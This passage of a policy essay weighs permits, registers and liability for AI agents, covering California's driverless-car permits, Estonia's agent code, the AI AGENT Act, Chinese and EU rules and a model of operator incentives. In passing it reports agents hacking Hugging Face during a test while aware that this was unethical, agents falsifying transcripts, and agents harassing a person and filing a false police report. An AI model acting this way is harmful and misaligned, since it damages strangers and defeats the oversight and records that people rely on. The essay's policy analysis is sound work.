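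Copying creates a worse problem, because nobody can recall the copies of OpenClaw that people have installed on their own computers. Cruise could stop its whole fleet, and the police could impound any car that kept going. The analogy fails for free software of this kind because withdrawing a permit would not stop the agents. It works better for an agent that runs as a service, since the provider can switch it off and usually has customers or assets in some regulator's territory. Whoever offers the service in that territory would hold the permit, wherever the servers are. Authorities could also share evidence. California requires truck manufacturers to complete 500,000 miles before driverless testing, but lets them drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other jurisdictions if they submit the same reports.

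Safety is harder to test in AI agents than in cars. Even cars have no exam with an agreed pass mark. The DMV looks at miles, crashes, system failures and the company's own safety case, then decides whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. But people broadly agree on what a crash is, and 50,000 miles of city driving tests much the same skills that a robotaxi will need later. Fifty thousand successful airline bookings would be little evidence of how an agent behaves in somebody's bank account. Good results on one test can also mislead, as Mythos 5's high score for resisting hijackers did.

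An authority therefore couldn't honestly certify an agent as safe for general use, but it could permit the agent to do certain tasks under certain conditions, and relax the conditions as evidence accumulated. California's stages work this way, with the human leaving the car only after a period of supervised driving. An agent might at first need a person to approve every purchase, and later be allowed to buy things on its own up to a low spending limit. The difficulty is commercial as much as technical, because a car that only works in San Francisco is still a useful taxi, while people want a general-purpose agent because it can work anywhere online.

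### Giving the permit to a company

California gives its test permits to manufacturers, which list their cars on the application. Each manufacturer must run a testing programme, pay for any damage and answer the DMV's questions. Several of these objections are based on the mistaken assumption that the state licenses the cars themselves. Like car manufacturers, companies that offer agents can be counted, although a complete list would be much longer than the AI Agent Index.

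When a manufacturer sells self-driving cars in California, it holds the deployment permit and the buyers don't need one. The manufacturer must keep the autonomous system switched off in a customer's car until the car has the required updates. If the DMV suspends the permit, the manufacturer has to stop further deployment of the affected feature and tell the owners why. Under this model, the woman in Leeds would not need a permit to send an agent to buy her ticket. The company providing the agent would hold the permit and would need to be able to turn the agent off.

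Some of the permit conditions would work well for agents. California's self-driving cars must save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in a read-only format, and the company must keep it for three years. Given the false transcripts in OpenAI's test, a similar requirement for agents' logs would be at least as valuable. Requiring companies to prove they can pay damages would also help victims, if the victims could identify the company. The $5 million figure is harder to carry over because it reflects the cost of road deaths and injuries, and nobody has comparable figures for agents.

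The model becomes awkward when someone builds an agent on another company's technology. California treats anyone who installs autonomous technology in a vehicle as a manufacturer, even if another company built the vehicle. A similar rule for agents would make a travel company responsible for a booking agent it built on another company's language model. That seems reasonable, since the travel company decides which accounts the agent can use and how much it can spend. But the rule would also cover a hobbyist who connects a free agent to an email account at home. Requiring $5 million of cover is fair for someone who converts a car in their garage, because the car could kill a stranger on its first trip, but it would be hard to justify for someone whose agent sorts their email.

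## What agent registers have governments proposed?

Governments that want to register AI agents have to decide who must register, just as California chose to give its permits to car manufacturers. Estonia would register an agent under the name of the person it works for. A bill in the US Senate would register the company that provides the agent. The European Union registers AI systems by purpose, so most agents will never enter its database. China issued a national standard on agents' digital identities in June 2026, but its older rules for AI companies probably matter more.

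### Estonia's agent code

Every Estonian resident has a personal identification code, and nearly all adults have an electronic identity card with two PINs. They use the first PIN to log in to public and private services, and the second to make digital signatures that have the same legal force as signatures on paper. An agent with both PINs could sign a contract, so lending credentials to an agent is riskier in Estonia than in most countries.

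In June 2026 Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to let AI agents act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit. He argues in the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* that people need to know whom an agent represents, what powers it has and who answers for its actions. Stan (2026) writes in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* that the aim is to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity.

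Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, writes in *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) that Estonia's plan gives agents no new rights or legal personhood. He was replying to some foreign coverage suggesting that the country was creating a new kind of legal person, including a Bloomberg headline that said bots would get legal rights. In his personal view, the plan modestly extends the systems that Estonians already use to prove who they are and to authorise others to act for them. Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, also denies that the codes give agents identities of their own, although the government's June announcement had promised "digital identities for AI agents".

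The plan shrank over the following months. It would at first have let both individuals and companies register agents, and one person could have registered several. By October, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), only individuals would be able to register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. A shared register would link each agent code to a person, so authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

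Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, Teige reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a code. Before any codes can be created, the Riigikogu, the country's parliament, must pass the bill, normally after three readings.

Registration would be voluntary. An Estonian who registered an agent could show that it was acting for her, and in what capacity, without pretending that she had done everything herself. People who didn't register their agents could presumably keep using them, since Daily Baltic describes no penalty for using an agent without a code.

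Vahtras defends the scheme by pointing out that people already have agents read their emails, review their bank balances and compare mobile phone plans. An agent can also find a cheaper flight, choose a seat and pay, and customers may give it their card details for this. She thinks the risks of such uses show why the state should regulate agents.

Estonian experts have warned that the register could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims. The critics include Cybernetica, a company that helped build the data exchange that Estonia's public services run on.

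The register might not address the danger in Vahtras' own flight example, which is that the agent holds the customer's card number. An agent with a code in an Estonian register would still hold that number. A foreign airline will still need the number to take payment, and it probably can't look up the code. A single-use virtual card with a €200 limit would reduce the risk directly, without any registration.

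As with other agent IDs, someone could also copy a code to a different agent if no cryptographic key backs it, and the register would then lead investigators to the wrong person. Each person could register only one agent, so somebody with one for email and another for shopping would have to leave one unregistered.

The code would be most useful for attribution when an honest person's agent makes a mistake in dealing with a public service. The official could see that software had filed the declaration and ask the person to correct it. The code would have done little for Scott Shambaugh, because the operator of the agent that attacked him wanted to stay anonymous and would have had no reason to register.

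### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act gives companies a much stronger reason to register by offering access to the largest online platforms. Warner released a draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, when the Congressional Record (2026) listed no co-sponsors. It was still pending in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. Like the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

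Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he cited the break-in when presenting the bill. The two are only loosely connected, because the bill concerns agents that shop, post and manage accounts for consumers, and OpenAI's agents were doing none of these things.

The June draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), calls such an agent a "custodial user agent". This is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The draft calls anyone who offers one a "provider".

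Every user of a large platform would have the right to appoint such an agent to handle purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents and offer competitors the same access it gives its own assistant. An agent would have no more access than its user.

A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Amazon qualifies. An airline might not, since even the biggest American carriers fly far fewer than 50 million people a month, but it could if every frequent-flyer member counts as a customer. A hotel with its own website could still refuse agents as it pleased.

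Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares this part of the bill with the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the Federal Communications Commission made telephone companies let customers connect devices made by other firms. She also compares it with the European Union's Digital Markets Act, whose similar rules have proved hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

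### Getting onto the FTC's register

Under the draft, a provider must register with the FTC before any of its agents uses a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or an outside certification body it recognises would then have to evaluate the registration within 180 days.

The FTC could set special terms for agents in sensitive settings, such as a limit on what an agent may do in someone's bank account. It would also have to set up a procedure for removing providers that violate their duties. But the draft gives it no express power to refuse a first registration and does not specify what happens to an agent during the evaluation.

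Warner's office describes the result as a registry of trusted, secure agents. CyberScoop's headline, *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, goes a little further than the draft supports, because if the FTC chose self-attestation, an agent could apparently be on the list for almost six months before anyone vetted it. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says registration should keep out malicious software that poses as helpful, and gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That app's developer would probably have promised to protect users' data, so keeping out similar software depends a good deal on the evaluation.

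Outside certification would be optional. A certification body would publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the Act and periodically assess agents against them. A certified provider would have a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would have to prove that the provider had broken its duties. No single provider or platform could own the certifier or supply most of its revenue, but the certifier could still earn all its revenue from the industry as a whole, which would give it some reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of the mortgage securities they issued.

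The draft's definition of a provider also includes a person who runs an agent only for themselves. A programmer with OpenClaw on a home computer would have to register with a federal agency before sending it through Amazon's interface, and would take on the same legal duties as Google. Self-attestation might reduce registration to a short form. The result is still odd, because most of the duties are meant to protect users from their agents' providers, and here the user is the provider.

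### What a registered agent owes, and to whom

A registered agent must put its user's interests ahead of its provider's. It may not cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must protect the user's data and may not sell it or use it for advertising. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users cannot waive these protections.

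If this rule covered the woman in Leeds, her agent could not choose a more expensive flight to earn its maker a commission from the airline. It could hand the hotel search to another company's agent only with her specific permission, and that agent would then owe her the same duties. The rule addresses part of the sub-agent problem, but the hotel would still need a technical way to check that she had agreed.

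Almost all these duties protect the user, but in the cases that have caused the most alarm, agents harmed strangers. An agent that wrote a cruel blog post about someone at its user's request would be following directions. The duty of care might cover such conduct if courts read it broadly, and platforms could block an agent that repeatedly facilitates malicious activity. For other harm to businesses and the government, the draft relies on a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals on fraud, misuse and honest mistakes.

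The record-keeping rule has the same limitation. A provider must keep real-time records of what an agent does and show them to the user on request, but users may tell the agent to delete them. This is sensible for someone who doesn't want a permanent history of their shopping, but it would also let a fraudster erase the evidence. California's rule for self-driving cars, by contrast, requires the company to keep crash data for three years.

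The draft treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule and counts each affected user as a separate violation. At the current maximum of roughly $53,000 per violation, a provider whose agent mishandled the data of 10,000 users could in theory owe more than $500 million in penalties. A hobbyist with one user would face a much smaller risk.

### When a platform may block an agent

The draft lets a platform block an agent on three grounds: the provider has not registered, the agent repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity, or the customer has withdrawn consent. A platform that caught an agent in a single fraud could not rely on the second ground, because of the word "repeatedly".

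It would have to use its security rules instead. Large platforms must set privacy and security standards for agents where these are reasonably necessary to address a threat, and file them with the FTC, which makes them public. A platform that refuses an agent under these standards must give its reasons to the FTC and the agent's provider. The provider then has 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that number in brackets, which usually means the drafters have not settled it. The agent may stay blocked in the meantime. Its provider can appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's own information did not support it.

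Platforms may also limit how many requests an agent makes and charge for any excess in proportion to the cost and risk of serving it. Warner's office has in mind agents that check a product's price thousands of times an hour.

The draft does not include lost advertising among these grounds, so Amazon could not block a registered agent for skipping the personalised parts of its pages, which is one of its complaints about AI agents. Amazon would have a stronger position against Meta's Muse, which Amazon says does not identify itself, because Meta would have to register and use the interface before claiming any right of access.

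The draft allows a platform to block an unregistered agent but does not require it to. Amazon, for example, could let in an unregistered provider's agents under a private deal. Warner's office writes in its summary that only registered agents will be able to use large platforms, which is stricter than the draft.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user on the platform. Perplexity's Comet works this way, and the Ninth Circuit held in August that Perplexity was not accessing Amazon's computers by supplying it. A company that can reach Amazon's customers through their browsers may see little reason to register and take on duties of loyalty, particularly if it earns money from advertising. Registering would become more attractive if platforms got better at blocking such agents, since Amazon could not block registered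 competitors without a reason.

### Can the FTC tell whether an agent is loyal?

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that anyone can yet verify what the June draft demands of agents. A reliable record of an agent's goals and reasoning might reveal that it was secretly working for the platform. But models' explanations of their own reasoning are not reliable enough for this, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them.

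The draft requires records only of an agent's actions, which is less than this criticism implies. Providers can already log purchases and messages. Given the false entries in the OpenAI transcripts, they would be wise to use logging software that the agent cannot alter. Goodman's objection is stronger for the duty of loyalty, because a list of purchases often doesn't show why the agent made them.

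Goodman sees a related difficulty in working out what the user wanted. People care about price and quality, but also about status, ethics and looks, and their preferences can conflict. If an agent books a £190 flight when there was one for £150, it may have inferred from earlier trips that its user hates early mornings, or it may have been steering business to an airline that pays its provider. She warns that an honest mistake of this kind may be hard to distinguish from self-dealing.

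The FTC might be able to detect self-dealing by looking at many bookings at once. If a provider's agents chose the same airline far more often than independent agents did with similar instructions, the FTC would have grounds to investigate. But it would need records from thousands of users, and the draft gives the records to each user separately.

Goodman's third concern is that some of the bill's provisions, especially registration, may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. An agency that can remove a company from the register can cut it off from the customers of every large platform that chooses to enforce the rule. A president could use this power against a company he disliked, and courts might take months to reverse the removal.

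She does not consider the technical gaps fatal, provided government institutions are strong enough to push companies and researchers to fill them. The draft sets a tight schedule for this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols, or write model standards, for delegation, revocation and verifying an agent's registration. Platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline. Both deadlines look optimistic given the state of the delegation standards at the end of 2026.

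### China's standard and its filing rules

The June 2026 standard may not require anyone in China to give an agent a digital identity. Under Chinese law, national standards are either mandatory or recommended, and companies can choose whether to adopt recommended ones. The great majority are recommended, including most technical standards for how systems communicate. A recommended standard gains legal force if a law or regulation refers to it. Before then, companies may still need to follow it if government buyers or large platforms insist on it.

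An identity standard can specify what an agent's identity should contain and how other systems check it, but a register also needs someone to issue the identities and keep the records.

China's filing duties are older and clearly binding. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. They submit their name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Because they file after launch, this is a registration requirement rather than a permit.

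The rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are stricter in practice. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or similar service with the potential to influence opinion must complete a security assessment and a filing. Officials test the model, and the company cannot safely launch until they accept the filing. A company that builds its product on another company's filed model can generally register with its local regulator through a simpler process.

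A consumer agent built on a language model could easily fall under these rules, but they apply only to services offered to the public in China. They don't cover a company that uses agents only internally or a laboratory testing an unreleased model. Approval applies to the service as a whole, and an agent carries no record of the filing when it visits a website. If an agent's identity under the June standard led back to the filing, a website could see that the agent came from an approved service.

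### The EU's database and its disclosure rule

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by intended purpose and has no separate rules for agents. An agent is covered if its purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, which includes screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Before selling such a system or putting it into service, the provider must enter its own name and contact details in an EU database, along with the system's description and purpose. Public authorities that use such a system must register too. Most of the database will be open to the public, except for entries on policing and migration.

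An agent that ranks job applicants will therefore need an entry, unlike one that books flights. A general-purpose agent that can do both is a harder case. Its developer need not register it as high-risk if they did not intend it for recruitment. But under the Act, a business that gives such an agent a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider. A small firm that tells its shopping agent to sort CVs might take on the registration duty, and many of the Act's other obligations, without realising it.

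These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

Registration is compulsory, and a provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). In most cases, no authority has to approve the system first. Providers assess their own compliance, except for some biometric systems, which need an outside assessor. Authorities can later order a dangerous system off the market. The database gives agents nothing to present to a website, so an airline could not use it to find out whose agent was using its booking page.

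The duty to disclose AI interaction covers far more agents, and it kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. According to *The Framework Podcast* (2026), the EU published its guidelines on transparency only five days earlier. Providers must design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty also applies to free and open-source software.

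In the Lisbon case, the email to the hotel would probably need a line stating that an AI system wrote it. The Act can cover providers outside the EU if people inside it use the system's output, and the receptionist who reads the email is in Portugal. The airline's server is not a person, so the agent could search for fares, log in and pay without telling the airline that it is an AI system. The rule therefore leaves out most of what agents do on websites, where the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require disclosure.

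### Is any of them a permit?

People could run agents without Estonia's agent code, and providers register themselves in the EU database without waiting for approval, so neither is a permit.

The AI AGENT Act comes closer to a permit. A provider would have to act before using a platform's interface, and the FTC could attach conditions and later remove the provider. This would be something like a licence to use the interface, but the agent could still operate without it on every smaller website, and on any large one that chose to admit it. China's process for generative AI is the closest to a true permit, because officials can in effect stop a company from launching. However, it was designed mainly to control what AI systems tell the public, rather than what agents do on other people's websites.

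None of these schemes would clearly have covered the tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The Estonian and American proposals concern agents that serve a user, and the Chinese rules concern services for the public. The EU's AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

| Scheme | Who registers what | Compulsory? | What registration gives | Without it | Kind of rule |
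|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code (bill) | An individual registers one agent | No | Authorities can check whom the agent acts for | The agent has no code | Voluntary register |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | A provider registers with the FTC | Only for using large platforms' agent interfaces | A right of access to those platforms | A platform may block the agent | Register that rewards providers with access |
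| China's June 2026 standard | The standard covers agents' digital identities | Only if it is a mandatory standard or a regulation adopts it | A common way to recognise agents | Depends on who insists on it | Technical standard |
| China's generative AI filing | A company files a service for the public | Yes, if the service could influence opinion | Permission, in effect, to launch | The company cannot lawfully launch | Permit in practice, for services |
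| EU high-risk database | A provider registers a system | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Lawful sale, if the system meets the Act's other rules | Fines | Compulsory register |
| EU disclosure duty | Nobody registers | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Not applicable | Fines for failing to disclose | Disclosure rule |

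## Is it enough to hold operators liable?

The schemes in Estonia, the United States, China and the European Union all impose duties before anything has gone wrong. A simpler rule would let anyone run an agent and make them pay for the harm it does. Operators decide which accounts their agents can use and can see how the agents behave, so they should know better than an official which precautions are worth the money. If they had to cover every loss, they would have a reason to take the precautions that prevent more harm than they cost, and to skip the rest. Governments would not have to license agents, and the millions of people whose agents cause no harm would not have to fill in forms.

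Liability works only if the person held liable could have prevented the harm, and if the victim can find that person and collect the money.

### Who pays for the second ticket?

Suppose American law applies and the travel company's agent buys the woman in Leeds two tickets to Lisbon instead of one. The airline will want to keep both fares. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that people who make contracts through an AI agent can't escape them by pleading that they didn't know what the agent was doing. A Connecticut statute already lets electronic agents form contracts that no human has reviewed. Companies face the same problem when their own software deals with customers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot promised a price that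 the airline did not want to offer.

The woman may then try to recover the cost of the spare ticket from the travel company or the developer. Agency law does not directly cover a claim against the company, because it requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal rights and duties, which software is not. Under the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is liable for wrongs that fall within the authority they gave the agent, or that they approve afterwards, and for their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) therefore treats these rules as a guide for new law rather than applying them directly to software.

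Copying the rules on employers' liability too closely would create a bad incentive. An employer is generally liable for what its employees do but not for what independent contractors do, because it has less control over how contractors work. If courts reasoned the same way about software, operators could reduce their liability by supervising their agents less. The operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh admitted to barely supervising it, and would then have a better defence than a careful operator.

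Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer intended. Software doesn't have intentions in the way people do, so a company might escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin think nobody should get a lower duty of care this way, so they would ask instead whether the people involved took reasonable care. American law sometimes requires proof of a guilty state of mind, for instance when a public figure sues for defamation, because people might otherwise be too afraid of lawsuits to speak. Software has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

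On this approach, each party is responsible for the part it controls. The woman should take reasonable care over what she asks for. The travel company should set sensible limits and supervise the agent, and if it hosts the agent for others, it should make the agent reasonably safe for ordinary use. The developer is responsible for the design. Ayres and Balkin would borrow a test from product liability that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. An agent that buys things without asking for confirmation might fail this test, since a confirmation step is easy to add. A warning to users would not excuse an unreasonably dangerous design, and designers would also have to guard against misuse they could foresee.

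Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Both criteria favour holding developers and large operators liable rather than someone running a free agent at home. He also notes that if specialists are held to a higher standard, as they are in agency law, rich developers might avoid building agents for medicine or finance and leave these to smaller companies that would build them less safely.

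Plaintiffs are now testing American courts' reluctance to apply product liability to software. Florida pleaded both negligence and strict liability when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it mainly compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

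### Agents have nothing to lose

People who hire other people use incentives, monitoring and penalties to keep them honest. Kolt thinks all three work less well on AI agents. A salesperson on commission works harder because they want the money, but an agent doesn't want money unless somebody designs it to, and then its interests could conflict with its user's. Kolt adds that human agents often fail through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often fail because they aren't good enough at the task, which a bonus won't fix. This second point fits the wrong library book better than the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out competently even though they recognised that it was unethical.

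Monitoring is hard because agents act quickly and in large numbers, and people often use them for work they could not easily check. A second AI system can monitor the first, but it may have the same weaknesses. Monitoring also doesn't stop anything by itself. In June, OpenAI staff received an alert and let the test continue. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter software, and switching off an agent may be expensive if a business depends on it.

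These are good reasons not to make agents themselves liable, an idea that Hadfield raised in 2024. As the economist Shruti Rajagopalan says in a remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Corporations are legal persons too, but they act through human officers whom a court can question, prosecute and replace. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan warns that some agents have no identifiable human in that position. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that attributing an agent's conduct to people would achieve the practical aims of those who support AI personhood.

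Operators do respond to money, so liability can still work if the threat of a large bill leads them to engineer their agents better. Desai and Riedl, who are fairly optimistic about this, argue that agents are software and that companies should control them as such, partly by making them work through APIs, which accept only certain requests. An API could block the purchase of the second ticket, whatever the agent had concluded about the woman's wishes, but not if the agent used the ordinary website instead.

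### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He sued under existing law, using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Kolt doubts that courts should require foreseeability when agents behave so unpredictably. Bonta argues that nobody had to predict the particular attack to see that one was likely. This seems right for a company running hacking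 exercises with its safety filters off, but it would be harder to make that argument against a person whose shopping agent broke into something.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta also accuses the company of misleading customers about its safeguards and withholding details from his office. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

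The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading promise. The injunction may matter more than the money, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests agents, which would resemble a permit condition imposed after the harm. But the state sued four months after the attack and any order will take longer, whereas the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after its car dragged a pedestrian.

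Four non-profit groups brought a similar case that month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites accounts of agents sending a false report to the Philadelphia police and getting into an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation. The groups want court orders rather than damages. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for organisations that the agents never attacked.

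Both cases are against well-known companies with money, lawyers and published safety promises, so they will reveal little about how liability works against an operator who has none of these.

### The Chinese court's fault rule

China's Supreme People's Court took a more cautious approach in an opinion of 7 September 2026 on AI disputes. Victims must prove that somebody was at fault unless another law says otherwise, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The court said it wanted to avoid burdening a young industry with excessive liability. The opinion is a policy document that guides judges in applying existing law. It creates no new law but carries a lot of weight in practice.

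Judges deciding whether someone was at fault should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control it. Much will depend on how judges treat autonomy. They could require more care from someone who gives an agent a free hand, or they could accept that person's lack of control as an excuse, which would reproduce the bad incentive in agency law.

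Legal Daily's *规则转译* ("Translating the Rules", 2026) reports that the opinion treats self-driving cars and other physical AI products differently, under product liability, because they directly affect people's bodies and property. A booking agent has no physical form, so a victim would probably have to prove fault, and the evidence would usually be in the operator's logs. In copyright disputes, the court lets judges require AI developers to produce records of how they trained their models. A similar rule for agents' logs would help victims a good deal.

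*以人为本智能向善* ("People First, AI for Good", People's Court Daily, 2026) reports that someone who offers open-source code free of charge and openly explains its functions and security risks may escape liability in intellectual property cases. If judges extended this protection to agents like OpenClaw, victims would have to rely on finding the person who ran the software.

In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim for ¥100,000 that a company's chatbot had promised him if its answer was wrong. The court found that the software was not a legal subject and could not act as the company's representative, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Air Canada's case, which the airline lost, was different because it had put its chatbot in charge of answering its own customers. An agent that negotiates purchases is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, and businesses would be reluctant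 to deal with it if its user could back out of every bad deal it made.

### When liability falls short

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that should decide between lawsuits after harm occurs and regulation beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether wrongdoers can pay, whether they will face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

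If the people creating a risk understand it best, the law can leave the precautions to them and make them pay for the harm. Regulation works better when an authority understands the risk better than they do. OpenAI knew far more about its tests than any official, but a hobbyist who installs OpenClaw is unlikely to know how often the model inside it attacks strangers. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested several developers' models, has a much better idea. The same authority might therefore have a lot to teach a large developer's customers, even if it has little to teach the developer.

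Liability also deters people less when they can't pay damages. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof (Shavell, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986). Someone with $5,000 in the bank has the same amount at stake whether their agent does $10,000 of damage or $10 million. Agents make this problem worse, because someone with very little money can now run software capable of breaking into a company.

Other wrongdoers never face a lawsuit. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The victim may not know that an agent was involved, or whose it was. Sometimes the operator is easy to find, but no victim has lost enough to justify suing. If an agent cheats 10,000 people out of £20 each, it has done £200,000 of harm, but a lawyer's first letter would cost any one victim more than £20.

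Liability would cost less to administer than permits, because courts deal only with agents that cause harm and lead to a dispute, while a permit office would have to process every applicant.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both liability and regulation is usually better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and wrongdoers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

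### What care is worth to the operator

An example makes these weaknesses easier to compare. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a precaution such as live monitoring would cut that chance to 0.2%. The precaution costs the operator $20,000 and prevents $80,000 of harm on average (0.8% × $10 million), so society is $60,000 better off if the operator pays for it.

The operator sees a different sum. If harm occurs, it pays only if someone traces the harm to it and wins in court, and it can't pay more than it has. For simplicity, assume that a victim who traces the operator always wins. A self-interested operator will then take care only when

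cost of care < (fall in the chance of harm) × (amount it can pay) × (chance of being traced).

The amount an operator can pay includes any insurance, up to the full $10 million of harm. An operator that can pay $1 million and has a 30% chance of being traced saves $2,400 in expected liability by taking care (0.8% × $1 million × 30%). Taking care costs $20,000, so the operator won't do it.

| What the operator can pay | Chance of being traced | Expected saving from care | Worth spending $20,000? |
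|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 30% | $2,400 | No |
| $1 million | 100% | $8,000 | No |
| $10 million, with insurance | 30% | $24,000 | Yes, barely |
| $10 million, with insurance | 100% | $80,000 | Yes |

With a perfect identifier, the operator would always be traced, but it still wouldn't take care, because it can pay only a tenth of the harm. It would need at least $2.5 million at stake for care to be worthwhile. With full insurance, even a 30% chance of being traced would be just enough to make it take care. For this operator, lack of money matters more than anonymity, but victims would still go uncompensated in 70% of cases if tracing didn't improve.

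The formula assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule like China's, a careful operator owes nothing even if harm occurs, so taking care saves it the full damages it would otherwise expect to pay. That saving is $3,000 if the chance of being traced is 30% and $10,000 if it is 100%, both still too little to motivate care. Courts could multiply damages to make up for the wrongdoers who are never caught. That might influence a rich company, but it wouldn't deter someone who would already lose everything under ordinary damages.

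Identifiers are more useful when the operator has money. A company able to pay the full $10 million would skip the precaution if its chance of being traced were 10%, because care would save it only $8,000. It would pay for the precaution if an identifier made tracing certain. Identifiers don't solve the problem when an operator lacks assets, can't be proved careless or is abroad, and they have no effect on operators who remove them.

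The threat of liability can fail to make an operator careful even when the operator is easy to find and could pay for a great deal of damage, as was true of OpenAI. An operator acts on its own estimate of the risk, and OpenAI says its leaders did not understand what the messages between agents meant. A company that thinks the chance of harm is close to zero won't spend much on reducing it, however much it would have to pay if harm occurred. An outside inspector can improve on liability here only by estimating the risk better than the company does.

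### Will insurers cover agents?

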